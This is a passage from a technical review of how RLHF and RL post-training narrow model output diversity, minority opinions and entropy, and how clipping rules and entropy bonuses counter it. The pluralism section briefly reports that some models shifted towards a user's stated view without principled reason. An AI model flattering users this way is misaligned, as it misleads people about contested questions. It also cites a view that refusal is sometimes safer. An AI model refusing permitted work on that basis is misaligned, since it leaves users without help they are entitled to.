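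In another experiment, the researchers kept the same pool of raters and changed how the ratings were combined. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of that difference may come from the amount of data, because majority voting reduced 5,475 ratings to at most one label for each of 1,761 responses. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents minority views better. The experiments show that the choice of raters and the way their ratings are combined both affect the trained model, even when the strength of optimisation stays the same.

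### The MaxMin-RLHF result

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between the score of the best model for that group and the score of the shared model, both under the group's own reward and with the KL penalty included. The theorem states that

gap ≥ λ·ε·(1 − η) / (64·β²·L·D²)

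where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. D limits the size of the features from which the reward model computes its score, and λ and L are further constants of the set-up.

The proof assumes that the number of groups is finite, that Bradley–Terry rewards linear in those features describe both each group's preferences and the average, and that training reaches the exact KL-penalised optimum. It also requires ε to be positive, which means that the group differs from some other group by more than any of the remaining groups do.

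With two groups of 70% and 30%, the factor 1 − η is 0.3 for the majority and 0.7 for the minority, so both lose something but the minority's guaranteed loss is greater. The exact formula is doubtful because the proof sketch squares the difference between the rewards, which would give ε²(1 − η)² instead of ε(1 − η). The guaranteed loss would still be greater for smaller groups.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for the result that no single model can be best for everybody if people want different things and the model can't tell who is asking. A model that recommended the two dishes in a 70–30 ratio would also fall short for both groups, so the theorem is no reason to think that preserving entropy would close the gap.

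The team also showed the damage in experiments. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes, and trained one reward model on mixtures of the two groups' choices.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority (%) | Accuracy for minority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8 | 48.8 |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4 | 45.2 |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6 | 42.0 |

When the majority outnumbered the minority by at least two to one, the reward model picked the response the minority disliked more often than the one the minority preferred. The researchers measured this before any reinforcement learning, so entropy collapse can't be the cause.

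### Rewards for raters who disagree

One remedy is to train a reward model for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They retrain each model on the choices of its assigned raters and repeat both steps. They then train the language model on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

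In one test, this model's answers beat those of the starting model 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. A model trained on a single reward from a 10-to-1 mixture did so 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so differences of a few points mean little.

A rule that maximises the worst-off group's reward doesn't necessarily represent groups in proportion to their size. If each of two groups values its own dish at 1 and the other's at 0, the best policy under this rule recommends each dish half the time, whether the minority is 30% of the population or 3%. Entropy is then at its maximum of 0.69 nats, but the policy over-represents the minority.

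Groups may also be a poor guide to what individuals want. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity, and found scores of only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) points out that many other methods need similar information, either a group label or a user's history.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) avoids group labels by training a small set of reward models with weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one answer equals the share of raters who prefer it. In the two-dish example, a reward model that prefers A could have a weight of 0.7 and one that prefers B a weight of 0.3. Developers would train a language model on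 each reward model and choose between the language models at random according to the weights. Even if each language model collapsed to a single answer, together they would still give the two answers in a 70–30 ratio.

The set of reward models doesn't need to grow with the number of raters. If k equally weighted reward models each match a randomly chosen rater, the expected squared error on a pair that raters split 70 to 30 is 0.7 × 0.3 / k, or about 0.026 for eight models. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard (NP-hard) even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so the researchers add one reward model at a time, training each on the errors that remain.

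On four datasets, two to four reward models often matched the vote shares better than any single deterministic reward model could. But that comparison assumes the single model always sides completely with one answer. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can express a 70% vote as a reward gap of 0.85, and the experiment doesn't show that the set would beat one trained on vote shares. A set is more clearly better for coherence, because each reward model can represent a consistent outlook across many questions. The researchers used the reward models to rank 100 sampled answers to each prompt and found that the rankings differed, but they didn't train a language model on each reward.

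Some alternatives to a single reward give minority views even less weight. Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward and looks for the policy whose answers do best against any rival policy in a vote. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare when each rater makes one comparison. But if one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the unpenalised solution always gives that answer, even if only 70% of raters prefer it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out more generally that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

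### Answering one person

Matching a population's proportions may be the wrong aim when a model is answering one person. If 100 people ask about the dishes and the model samples in a 70–30 ratio, about 30 get the vegan recommendation by chance, whatever their tastes, and none learns that opinion is divided. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that each user sees only the model's responses to their own stated view, so a model can match the population overall and still hide disagreement from each individual.

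Halpern and colleagues accept part of this objection in their work on pairwise calibration. They think that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than mirroring the population. On other questions, they suggest using the set of models to show several views side by side or letting users choose the one that suits them. However, a model tailored closely to each person can reinforce what that person already believes.

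The right approach also depends on what the raters are judging. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends separate training pipelines for different kinds of judgment. Xiao and colleagues likewise limit preference matching to prompts with no single correct answer. If 30% of raters pick the wrong capital of Australia, there is no reason to train a model to give their answer 30% of the time.

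A model can also describe the disagreement in its answer, just as it can state its confidence as a number. If it always replies "About 70% of customers prefer the meat dish and 30% the vegan one", its entropy is zero, but every user learns of both views. Reward training can preserve or remove this reply, depending on whether raters prefer it to a plain recommendation.

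## Minority views before and after post-training

A model can stop giving a minority's view when asked a plain question but still give it when asked for that view, so whether the model represents the view depends on how the question is asked.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent a range of views. Suppose a survey asks a city's residents whether to close the centre to private cars, and 80% say yes and 20% say no.

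Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population does, so here the model would answer yes in 80% of samples and no in 20%. Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A view held by 20% of residents would presumably qualify, so the model should give the case for both sides. Steerable pluralism means faithfully taking a particular perspective on request, such as that of a shopkeeper who opposes the closure.

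A model can fail at distributional pluralism and have the other two kinds:

| Kind of pluralism | Request | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Answer yes or no (100 samples) | 99 yes, 1 no | Fail |
| Overton | Discuss the question | The case for and the case against | Pass |
| Steerable | Answer as a shopkeeper who opposes the closure | The case against | Pass |

Conversely, a model that answers only "yes" in 80% of samples and only "no" in the rest has distributional pluralism, but a reader can't tell from any single answer that opinion is divided. If the ratio stays the same whatever perspective the user requests, the model isn't steerable either.

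Each kind of pluralism has drawbacks. Distributional pluralism needs a target population and reproduces that population's harmful views in proportion to how common they are. Overton pluralism can give a fringe claim equal standing with a well-supported one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can seem to cover more views by listing more, including some with no support. It recommends checking whether answers include less common views. If a test weighted views by popularity, an answer that gave only the case for closing the centre would still score 80%.

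Two recent benchmarks measure coverage of viewpoints differently. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), OvertonBench relies on human judgments of whether a response represents a viewpoint. PluralEval extracts opinions from online discussions, groups similar ones, and uses a language model to check which of the grouped opinions a response expresses.

### Survey answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and 60 groups within it. The study used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and measured the probability each model gave to the letter of each answer.

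Their score is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to turn one distribution into the other. They divide this distance by its maximum and subtract the result from one. On the car question, a model that answers yes with a probability of 99% scores 0.81, because 19 percentage points of probability would have to move to match the residents.

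Every one of the 60 groups resembled the public as a whole more closely than any model did. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers resembled an exaggerated version of liberal and moderate opinion, with almost no probability left for any view but the most common one. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of about 99%.

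Text-davinci-003 matched very liberal people less well than the base model davinci did (0.711 against 0.768), and its match with very conservative people fell much further (0.661 against 0.772). A narrower range of answers could explain both drops, but the larger drop for very conservative people suggests that the model also favoured different answers. AI21's tuned model changed much less, so post-training doesn't always have this effect. These comparisons are approximate because the companies disclosed little about how they trained each model.

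A model can also drop a 20% minority entirely and still score fairly well. On the car question, a model that always says yes scores 0.80, while one that splits evenly scores only 0.70. If residents were divided 55 to 45, the same two models would score 0.55 and 0.95, so collapse lowers the score most on closely divided questions.

Sorensen and colleagues compared base models more directly with their post-trained versions. They used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national surveys, and 120 items from a personality test. The table gives some of their survey results. Jensen–Shannon distance is zero when two distributions match and rises as they diverge. The last column gives the distance after the team randomly shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options.

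| Base model → post-trained model | Post-training | Entropy | Distance from US answers | Distance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | Instruction tuning | 1.38 → 1.15 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | Instruction tuning | 1.38 → 0.67 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | RLHF | 1.20 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | RLHF | 1.19 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
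| Gemma 7B → Gemma 7B IT | Instruction tuning, RLHF | 1.40 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
| davinci-002 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unknown | 1.24 → 0.76 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 |

In all six pairs, the post-trained model had lower entropy and was further from US opinion. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this, since Tulu lost about as much entropy as the Llama 2 chat models through instruction tuning alone. The US answers had an entropy of 0.99. The base models spread their probability more widely than the public did, and all the post-trained models except Alpaca spread it more narrowly.

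*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results as about 50% less entropy after alignment, matching the statement in the original paper's appendix that the base models had 100% more entropy on average. The original paper's figures support this for the three models known to have gone through RLHF, where the average drop was 49% on the survey questions and 50% on the personality items. But 50% is too high for all six pairs, where the average drop was 43% on the survey questions and 35% on the personality items. Entropy rose slightly in the GPT pair on the personality items.

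The shuffled results help show whether the models' answers became narrower or moved to different options. Shuffling leaves entropy unchanged but removes any tendency to favour popular answers. In the three RLHF pairs, post-training increased the distance from US opinion by 0.13 to 0.16 without shuffling and by 0.15 to 0.16 with it, so narrowing alone could explain nearly all of the increase. Shuffling also increased the distance by about the same amount before and after post-training, which suggests that the chat models still favoured popular answers about as much as the base models did. This method separates the two effects only roughly, because such distances don't simply add up.

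Some of the narrowing may come from the multiple-choice format. Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter even for science questions, which don't involve opinion. Santurkar and colleagues caution that results from multiple-choice questions may not apply to open-ended answers.

### Answers that give both sides

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) tested open-ended answers to 434 contested yes-or-no questions. It compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the base model, the chat model, and an in-context version, which is the base model with three example questions and answers in its prompt. The in-context version behaves more like a chat model, although its network is unchanged. Each version answered every question five times, and GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both"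 or "other".

Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's answers presented both. The chat model's stance was also much more consistent across its five answers, and its wording varied less. The average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question was 0.17 for the base model, 0.23 for the in-context version and 0.36 for the chat model. Length may explain some of this increase, since the chat model's answers were about 11 times as long as the base model's and longer texts tend to share more common words.

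A chat model that always presents both sides shows every reader the minority view in a single answer. If a base model gives that view in 20% of its answers, a user would need to ask 11 times to have at least a 90% chance of seeing it.

These results suggest that minority views don't always vanish as answers become more uniform. On questions like these, a model can settle on a single response that includes the minority's view. The in-context version was also more consistent than the base model, so reward training isn't the only possible cause of greater uniformity.

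Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had dropped useful information. On 50 open-ended questions, mostly from online forums, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how fully the chat model's answer covered its content. Base-model answers with content missing from the chat model's answer were mostly unhelpful, so the researchers concluded that the chat model had lost little of value. This is weaker evidence about minority views, because GPT-4 has also been post-trained and might rate an unusual opinion as unhelpful.

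The "both" label also doesn't show whether an answer treats each side fairly or whether a third position has been lost. An answer with this label isn't always a good one. One of the contested questions is about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, where giving equal weight to both sides would mislead readers.

### Views that a model gives only on request

A view that rarely appears in a model's answers to a plain question may still be recoverable, meaning that it appears when the prompt calls for it, for example by describing a person who holds it or giving examples of that person's opinions. Suppose post-training reduces the share of "no" answers to the car question from 20% to 1%. If the model still answers "no" 95% of the time when asked to reply as an opponent of the closure, the view is recoverable. If it answers "no" only 30% of the time, the model has partly lost the ability to express that view.

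Santurkar and colleagues found that describing a group to a model recovered only part of the group's opinions. They tried to steer models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, describing each group in three ways. For each question, they counted whichever description brought the model closest to the group's real answers, so the results somewhat overstate how well this worked. Most models moved modestly closer to the groups but still matched some groups better than others.

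*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper led by the same researcher as *Position*, tested steering with examples. Models received a person's answers to some questions and predicted the same person's answer to another. Across a wide range of prediction tasks, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, the instruction-tuned models used examples as well as or better than their base models in most cases.

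The table gives results for the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Loss is the average log loss on people's actual answers. The last column is for the base model after the researchers trained it with their own method.

| Model | Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| | Loss (nats) | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
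| Qwen3 14B | Accuracy (%) | 41.1 | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| | Loss (nats) | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy (%) | 41.6 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| | Loss (nats) | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |

The instruction-tuned models predicted people's answers almost as accurately as the base models did, but two of them, Gemma and Qwen, had much higher losses. The geometric mean of the probabilities Gemma gave to people's actual answers fell from 22% to 1.7%. On this survey, the instruction-tuned models could still use the examples to choose a likely answer, but Gemma and Qwen had become far too confident in that choice. On other tasks, accuracy dropped, which suggests that they had also become worse at adapting to the person.

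Spectrum tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning on data with many valid outputs, such as different people's survey answers. It uses log loss, which rewards a model for matching the spread of those outputs. The results show that post-training doesn't have to reduce steerability. But the researchers started from base models, so they didn't test whether the method can restore views that an instruction-tuned model has lost.

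A user's opinion can also affect which views a model expresses. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* includes a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions of value, in which both models tended to move towards the user's stated view, often without a principled reason. A model that presents both sides in reply to a neutral question may therefore stop doing so once the user takes a side.

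### Simulated philosophers and survey respondents

Some newer studies have models play many different people and test whether the simulated group disagrees as much as the real one. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the profiles of 277 professional philosophers, which included their specialisms, where they studied and when they graduated. The models answered 100 philosophical questions as each philosopher, on a scale from accept to reject.

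The real philosophers' answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models' averages of 0.026 to 0.043. The models also relied too heavily on stereotypes. In a larger survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but the average difference in the simulations was 69 points.

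The study ran the models at temperature zero, so each model always gave its most probable answer. This may explain part of the collapse. Suppose 80% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a claim and 20% reject it, and a model's probabilities match those proportions. At temperature zero, the model still answers "accept" for every one of them, so its answers have a variance of zero, compared with 0.16 for the philosophers' answers. The same effect can also exaggerate the link between a person's specialism and their views. The comparison also covers different sets of answers, because the philosophers answered only 19% of the questions, while the models answered 36% to 70%.

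Shi and Haupt also used DPO to further train one model, Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer philosophers' actual positions to the opposite ones. The entropy of its answers fell by 8.6% and their variance by about a third, and it gave the same answer for every philosopher on 15 questions. This narrowing occurred even though the training data came from 226 philosophers who disagreed with one another. However, the links between answers to different questions became more realistic.

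Simulated members of the public show a similar lack of independence. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared people simulated by 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a survey of US adults, on 52 attitude questions. The simulated people's opinions followed a single underlying pattern much more closely than real people's did. So a model might reproduce the share of people who hold each minority view but still miss unusual combinations of views.

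Letting simulated people talk to each other can reduce variety further. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that they converged on shared ways of framing an issue even without being told to seek agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave simulated groups the initial answers of real people who had discussed a logic puzzle. In one comparison, the simulated groups reached full agreement more often than the real ones, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. The task doesn't test opinion, because the puzzle has a right answer, but the simulated groups' agreement didn't track accuracy.

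### Recognising different views

A model also has to tell views apart before it can present them. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 762 arguments for and against claims on 100 controversial topics. The arguments came from Kialo, a debating site, and GPT-4o rewrote each one in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. The table compares the best of 12 models on each task with people.

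| Task | Best model | Accuracy (%) | Human accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a passage | QwQ-32B | 36.2 | 44.0 |
| Match a rewritten argument to its original | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 85.4 | 90.6 |
| Decide which side a mixed passage favours | GPT-4o | 76.4 | 85.6 |

People did better on all three tasks, although their counts were no closer on average than those of the best models. On the passages that every model miscounted, 71.5% of the models' answers were too high, often because the models counted two wordings of one opinion as two opinions. This could make an answer look more pluralistic than it is, since a list of five arguments may contain only two views.

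The benchmark doesn't show whether post-training weakens this skill, because it doesn't compare any base model with its post-trained version. It also tests whether models recognise views in a text, not whether they express them. A model could match a minority's argument to its original every time and still never mention that argument when asked about the topic.

### RLHF, RLVR and the fourth premise

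The clearest evidence of narrowing after RLHF comes from Llama 2 and Gemma. The other comparisons involve instruction tuning, DPO or several stages at once. None of these studies isolates the effect of RLVR. *Spectrum Tuning*, for example, compares base models only with finished ones, so the changes it found could have come from any stage of post-training.

The studies also tested finished models and didn't track policy entropy during reinforcement learning. Even if they had, low policy entropy on the training prompts wouldn't by itself show that opinions had narrowed. For example, the entropy collapse that Jin and colleagues measured during training on maths problems isn't direct evidence of how their model would answer a survey. RLHF can affect opinions directly, because raters may compare answers to contested questions, whereas RLVR on maths could change them only as a side effect.

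For RLHF, the evidence supports the fourth premise as a claim about what models say by default when they must choose one answer. It doesn't support the stronger claim that minority views disappear, because longer answers may include them and a suitable prompt can recover at least some of them.

OLMo 2 7B has separate checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, so researchers could test the effect of each stage. They could give each checkpoint the same survey questions as a forced choice, as an open question and with an instruction to answer from the minority's point of view. If RLVR reduced the minority view's share of answers only in the forced choice, the model could still express the view but would choose it less often in that format. A drop in all three formats would suggest that the model had become less able to express the view.

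## Entropy bonuses and clipping rules compared

Developers can keep entropy up during reinforcement learning by rewarding it directly, by changing how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability, or by weakening the updates that concentrate probability most. They usually want a model that solves more problems, so most tests measure accuracy and entropy. There is little evidence about how these methods affect calibration, and almost none about how they affect hedging or minority views.

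### A fixed entropy bonus

The simplest method adds α·H to the objective and keeps the weight α the same throughout training. Differentiating the entropy formula gives the push on each token's logit, before multiplying by α:

∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ·(ln pᵢ + H)

The entropy bonus pushes a token down if its probability is above exp(−H) and up if it is below. In the three-city example, H is 0.80 nats, so the threshold is 0.45. The push is −0.31 for "Canberra", +0.16 for "Sydney" and +0.15 for "Melbourne".

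Choosing α is difficult. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried five values on a partly trained 7B maths model, and none kept entropy steady. At 0.0001, entropy still sank towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, sooner at larger values. In an earlier experiment, though, 0.005 had prevented the collapse and given better test results than 0.001. The effect of α also depends on the data. With α at 0.001 and every other setting the same, entropy fell steadily on one maths dataset and rose steadily on another.

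The size of the vocabulary may explain why the margin is so narrow. Suppose that at some point in an answer one token is suitable, and each of the other 149,999 lowers the expected reward by 0.01. The best policy under the reward plus the bonus gives the suitable token a probability of

p = exp(0.01/α) / (exp(0.01/α) + 149,999)

The probability of choosing a suitable token is 99.97% at an entropy weight of α = 0.0005 but only 12.8% at α = 0.001, so doubling the weight makes the model choose unsuitable tokens most of the time. If the penalty for an unsuitable token is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the probability at α = 0.001 is 99.97% again, so that weight is safe. Real training won't match these figures exactly, because the penalty varies and a network can't set each probability separately.

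The right weight can also change during a run. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Two later versions with a fixed bonus either collapsed anyway or produced noise, depending on the weight. Verma attributes these failures to the bonus staying constant while the pressure towards collapse varies. One reason the pressure varies under GRPO is that once every sampled answer to a prompt is right, all the advantages are zero and only the bonus still acts on that prompt. *DAPO* reports that such prompts become more common as training proceeds.

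Extra entropy can also be useless. In Shen's *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), entropy grew out of control midway through training when the entropy bonus had a constant weight. Responses became longer and repeated the same reasoning, but test scores didn't improve.

### An adaptive coefficient

He and colleagues therefore adjust the weight during training. They set a target entropy of 0.2 nats and a coefficient c that starts at zero. After each training step, c rises by 0.005 if entropy is below the target and falls by 0.005 if it is above. The bonus applies only when entropy is at or below the target:

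α = c if H ≤ 0.2, otherwise α = 0

Three steps in a row below the target bring c to 0.015. Once entropy passes 0.2, the bonus switches off. The target is only a floor, since the rule does not lower entropy that is above it. As written, the rule would also let c go negative if entropy stayed above the target for long, and the negative bonus would then speed up the next collapse. He and colleagues elsewhere define the weight as non-negative, so their code presumably stops c at zero.

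They tested the method on a run with four updates per batch, where entropy had collapsed quickly without it. The adaptive bonus prevented the collapse and raised test scores, but entropy remained unstable, and they advise against using the method with so many updates. With one or two updates per batch, it was stable enough for them to use in their released models. They suspect the instability comes from applying the bonus to the whole vocabulary, which raises the probability of many unintended tokens. Shen's method, AEnt, computes entropy over a smaller set of tokens and also adapts the weight. It kept entropy and response length under control, with test scores similar to those of a constant weight. However, the smaller set may leave out useful tokens.

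The adaptive run by Jin and colleagues described earlier had a target of 0.366 nats, the model's entropy before training, and reached 45.4% in maths. A second run with a target of 0.2 nats reached 43.1%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. These results don't suggest that a higher target lowers accuracy, but they don't show a reliable gain either.

### Raising the upper clipping limit

Clipping can have an effect only when training uses the same batch for more than one update. At the first update, every token's probability ratio is 1, so no token has reached a clipping limit.

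From the second update on, a limit on the ratio restricts unlikely tokens most. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token at 1% gets no further upward push in that round of updates once it reaches 1.2%. Clip-higher raises the limit to 0.28, so the token can reach 1.28%. A token at 90% would have to reach 108% to hit even the limit of 0.2, so clipping never limits its increase. In the *DAPO* experiments, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 20%.

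Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 allows only slightly larger increases per round, but they compound. A token whose probability rose by the full amount every round would go from 1% to over 50% in 22 rounds with a limit of 0.2 and in 16 with 0.28. *DAPO* leaves the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

Clip-higher raised entropy in their experiments but accounts for little of the recipe's improvement in accuracy. On AIME 2024, ordinary GRPO scored 30%. Leaving truncated answers out of the loss raised the score to 36%, and adding clip-higher raised it to 38%. A gradual penalty for overlong answers then brought it to 41%, and averaging the loss over tokens instead of answers brought it to 42%. Discarding prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong gave the largest gain, to 50%. Clip-higher's two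 points equal 0.6 of a question on the 30-question test. The team added the changes in only one order, so each change's contribution might differ in another order.

Cui and colleagues also found modest average gains from clip-higher. It raised average maths accuracy from 38.6% to 38.8% for a 7B model and from 45.8% to 47.2% for a 32B model, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code in an open training framework. The 32B model's scores changed much more on individual benchmarks, rising from 21.8% to 35.6% on AIME 2024 and falling from 84.2% to 77.2% on MATH-500.

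An upper clipping limit that works in one set-up can fail in another. He and colleagues found that limits of 0.25 and 0.265 prevented collapse and improved test results, but at 0.28 entropy rose sharply and performance didn't improve. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a limit of 0.28 raised entropy from 0.37 to 0.54 nats, and accuracy was one point lower than under ordinary GRPO. They point out that clip-higher sets no target for entropy, which can therefore drift.

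### What each limit does to entropy

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied the two limits separately. Its terms are easy to confuse with *DAPO*'s. It uses "clip-high" to mean the clipping that happens at the upper limit, so *DAPO*'s clip-higher, which raises that limit, reduces clip-high.

Training models on random rewards isolates the effect of clipping. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from such rewards cancel on average, so entropy should stay roughly constant. But with both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy further, and tightening the lower limit raised it.

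The effect of each clipping limit depends on how concentrated the probabilities already are. Suppose one token has a probability of 98% and another has 1%. The likely token can't rise by 20% of its current value, so the upper limit blocks increases almost only for unlikely tokens. This keeps them unlikely and lowers entropy. The likely token would have to fall to 78% to reach the lower limit, but the unlikely one would only have to fall to 0.8%. The lower limit therefore mostly blocks further decreases for unlikely tokens, which raises entropy.

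Language models usually meet this condition. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, the share of positions where the most likely token had a probability of at least 90% rose from 78% before training to 92% after 360 steps. In a network with random weights, whose probabilities are nearly uniform, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy.

The formal proof covers simplified updates, so the team also tested clipping with the AdamW optimiser and real rewards. They copied a model after its first update on a batch and gave the copies the same second update with different clipping rules. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. After that one update, entropy was about 0.0009 nats lower with ordinary clipping than with no clipping.

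The clipping rule therefore causes some entropy collapse, but it can't be the whole cause. Entropy also fell from 0.37 to 0.12 nats in Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch, where no token reaches a clipping limit.

Jin and colleagues' other clipping runs, all with four updates per batch, broadly fit this account. With both limits at 0.2, final entropy was 0.018 nats. Loosening the lower limit to 0.28 reduced entropy to 0.016, and tightening it to 0.12 raised entropy to 0.047. Removing clipping altogether raised entropy to 0.067, even though this also removes the protection that the lower limit gives unlikely tokens. That result is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that the upper limit has the larger effect.

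The sizes of the differences are harder to explain. Raising only the upper limit, from 0.2 to 0.28, gave an entropy eight times as high as removing both limits did. The lower limit may protect entropy more over a long training run than the one-update test suggests.

With real rewards, Park and colleagues compared three clipping settings on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three random seeds for each. They measured average accuracy and coverage, the share of maths questions with at least one right answer in 32 attempts. Removing the upper limit raised coverage from 53.5% to 58.5%, but average accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower limit instead reduced coverage to 50.2% and average accuracy to 35.6%. Coverage varied between seeds by about 3 to 5 points, so the gain is only suggestive. In a separate test of 15 combinations of limits on a 3B model, higher entropy was associated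 with higher coverage but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

### Acting on selected tokens

Cui and colleagues' methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. According to the figures given earlier, the top 0.02% of tokens accounted for more than a third of the total covariance.

Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update. In the settings given by *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which uses it as a baseline, Clip-Cov picks them at random from tokens with a covariance between 1 and 5. It leaves out 0.02% of the batch, or 200 tokens in a million.

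KL-Cov keeps the high-covariance tokens in the update but penalises changes to their probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies a KL penalty of weight 1 to the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance. The penalty measures divergence from the model that generated the current batch, so unlike GRPO's usual KL penalty, it doesn't tie the model to its starting point.

Cui and colleagues report that once entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, KL-Cov kept it more than ten times as high. In their tests, the 7B model's average maths accuracy rose from 38.6% with GRPO to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. The 32B model's rose from 45.8% with GRPO to 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. Clip-Cov scored slightly below GRPO on the AMC competition questions at both sizes, according to a table in verl's documentation, although the documentation describes improvements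 on every benchmark.

Jin and colleagues didn't reproduce the gain in accuracy. Clip-Cov scored 45.0% on average, the same as GRPO, and KL-Cov scored 43.5%. Coverage did improve, from 71.3% to 75.8% with Clip-Cov and 74.4% with KL-Cov.

They also tested whether the choice of tokens matters by ignoring an equal number of randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages. Average accuracy was 44.9%, about the same as with Clip-Cov, but entropy ended at 0.058 nats, compared with 0.209 for Clip-Cov. Coverage was 73.1%. Choosing tokens by covariance seems to help preserve entropy, even if it does little for accuracy.

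Clip-Cov can also fail badly. When Yu and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, the model solved 60.8% of the MATH500 problems after 3,600 steps but only 0.2% of them 400 steps later, and its accuracy never recovered. (Their results table gives 72.8% for the earlier checkpoint, and they don't explain the difference.) Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. When nearly every answer is wrong, the advantages in most groups are zero, and GRPO has almost nothing to learn from. Clip-Cov couldn't help the model recover because few tokens met its conditions. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen or that Clip-Cov started this one.

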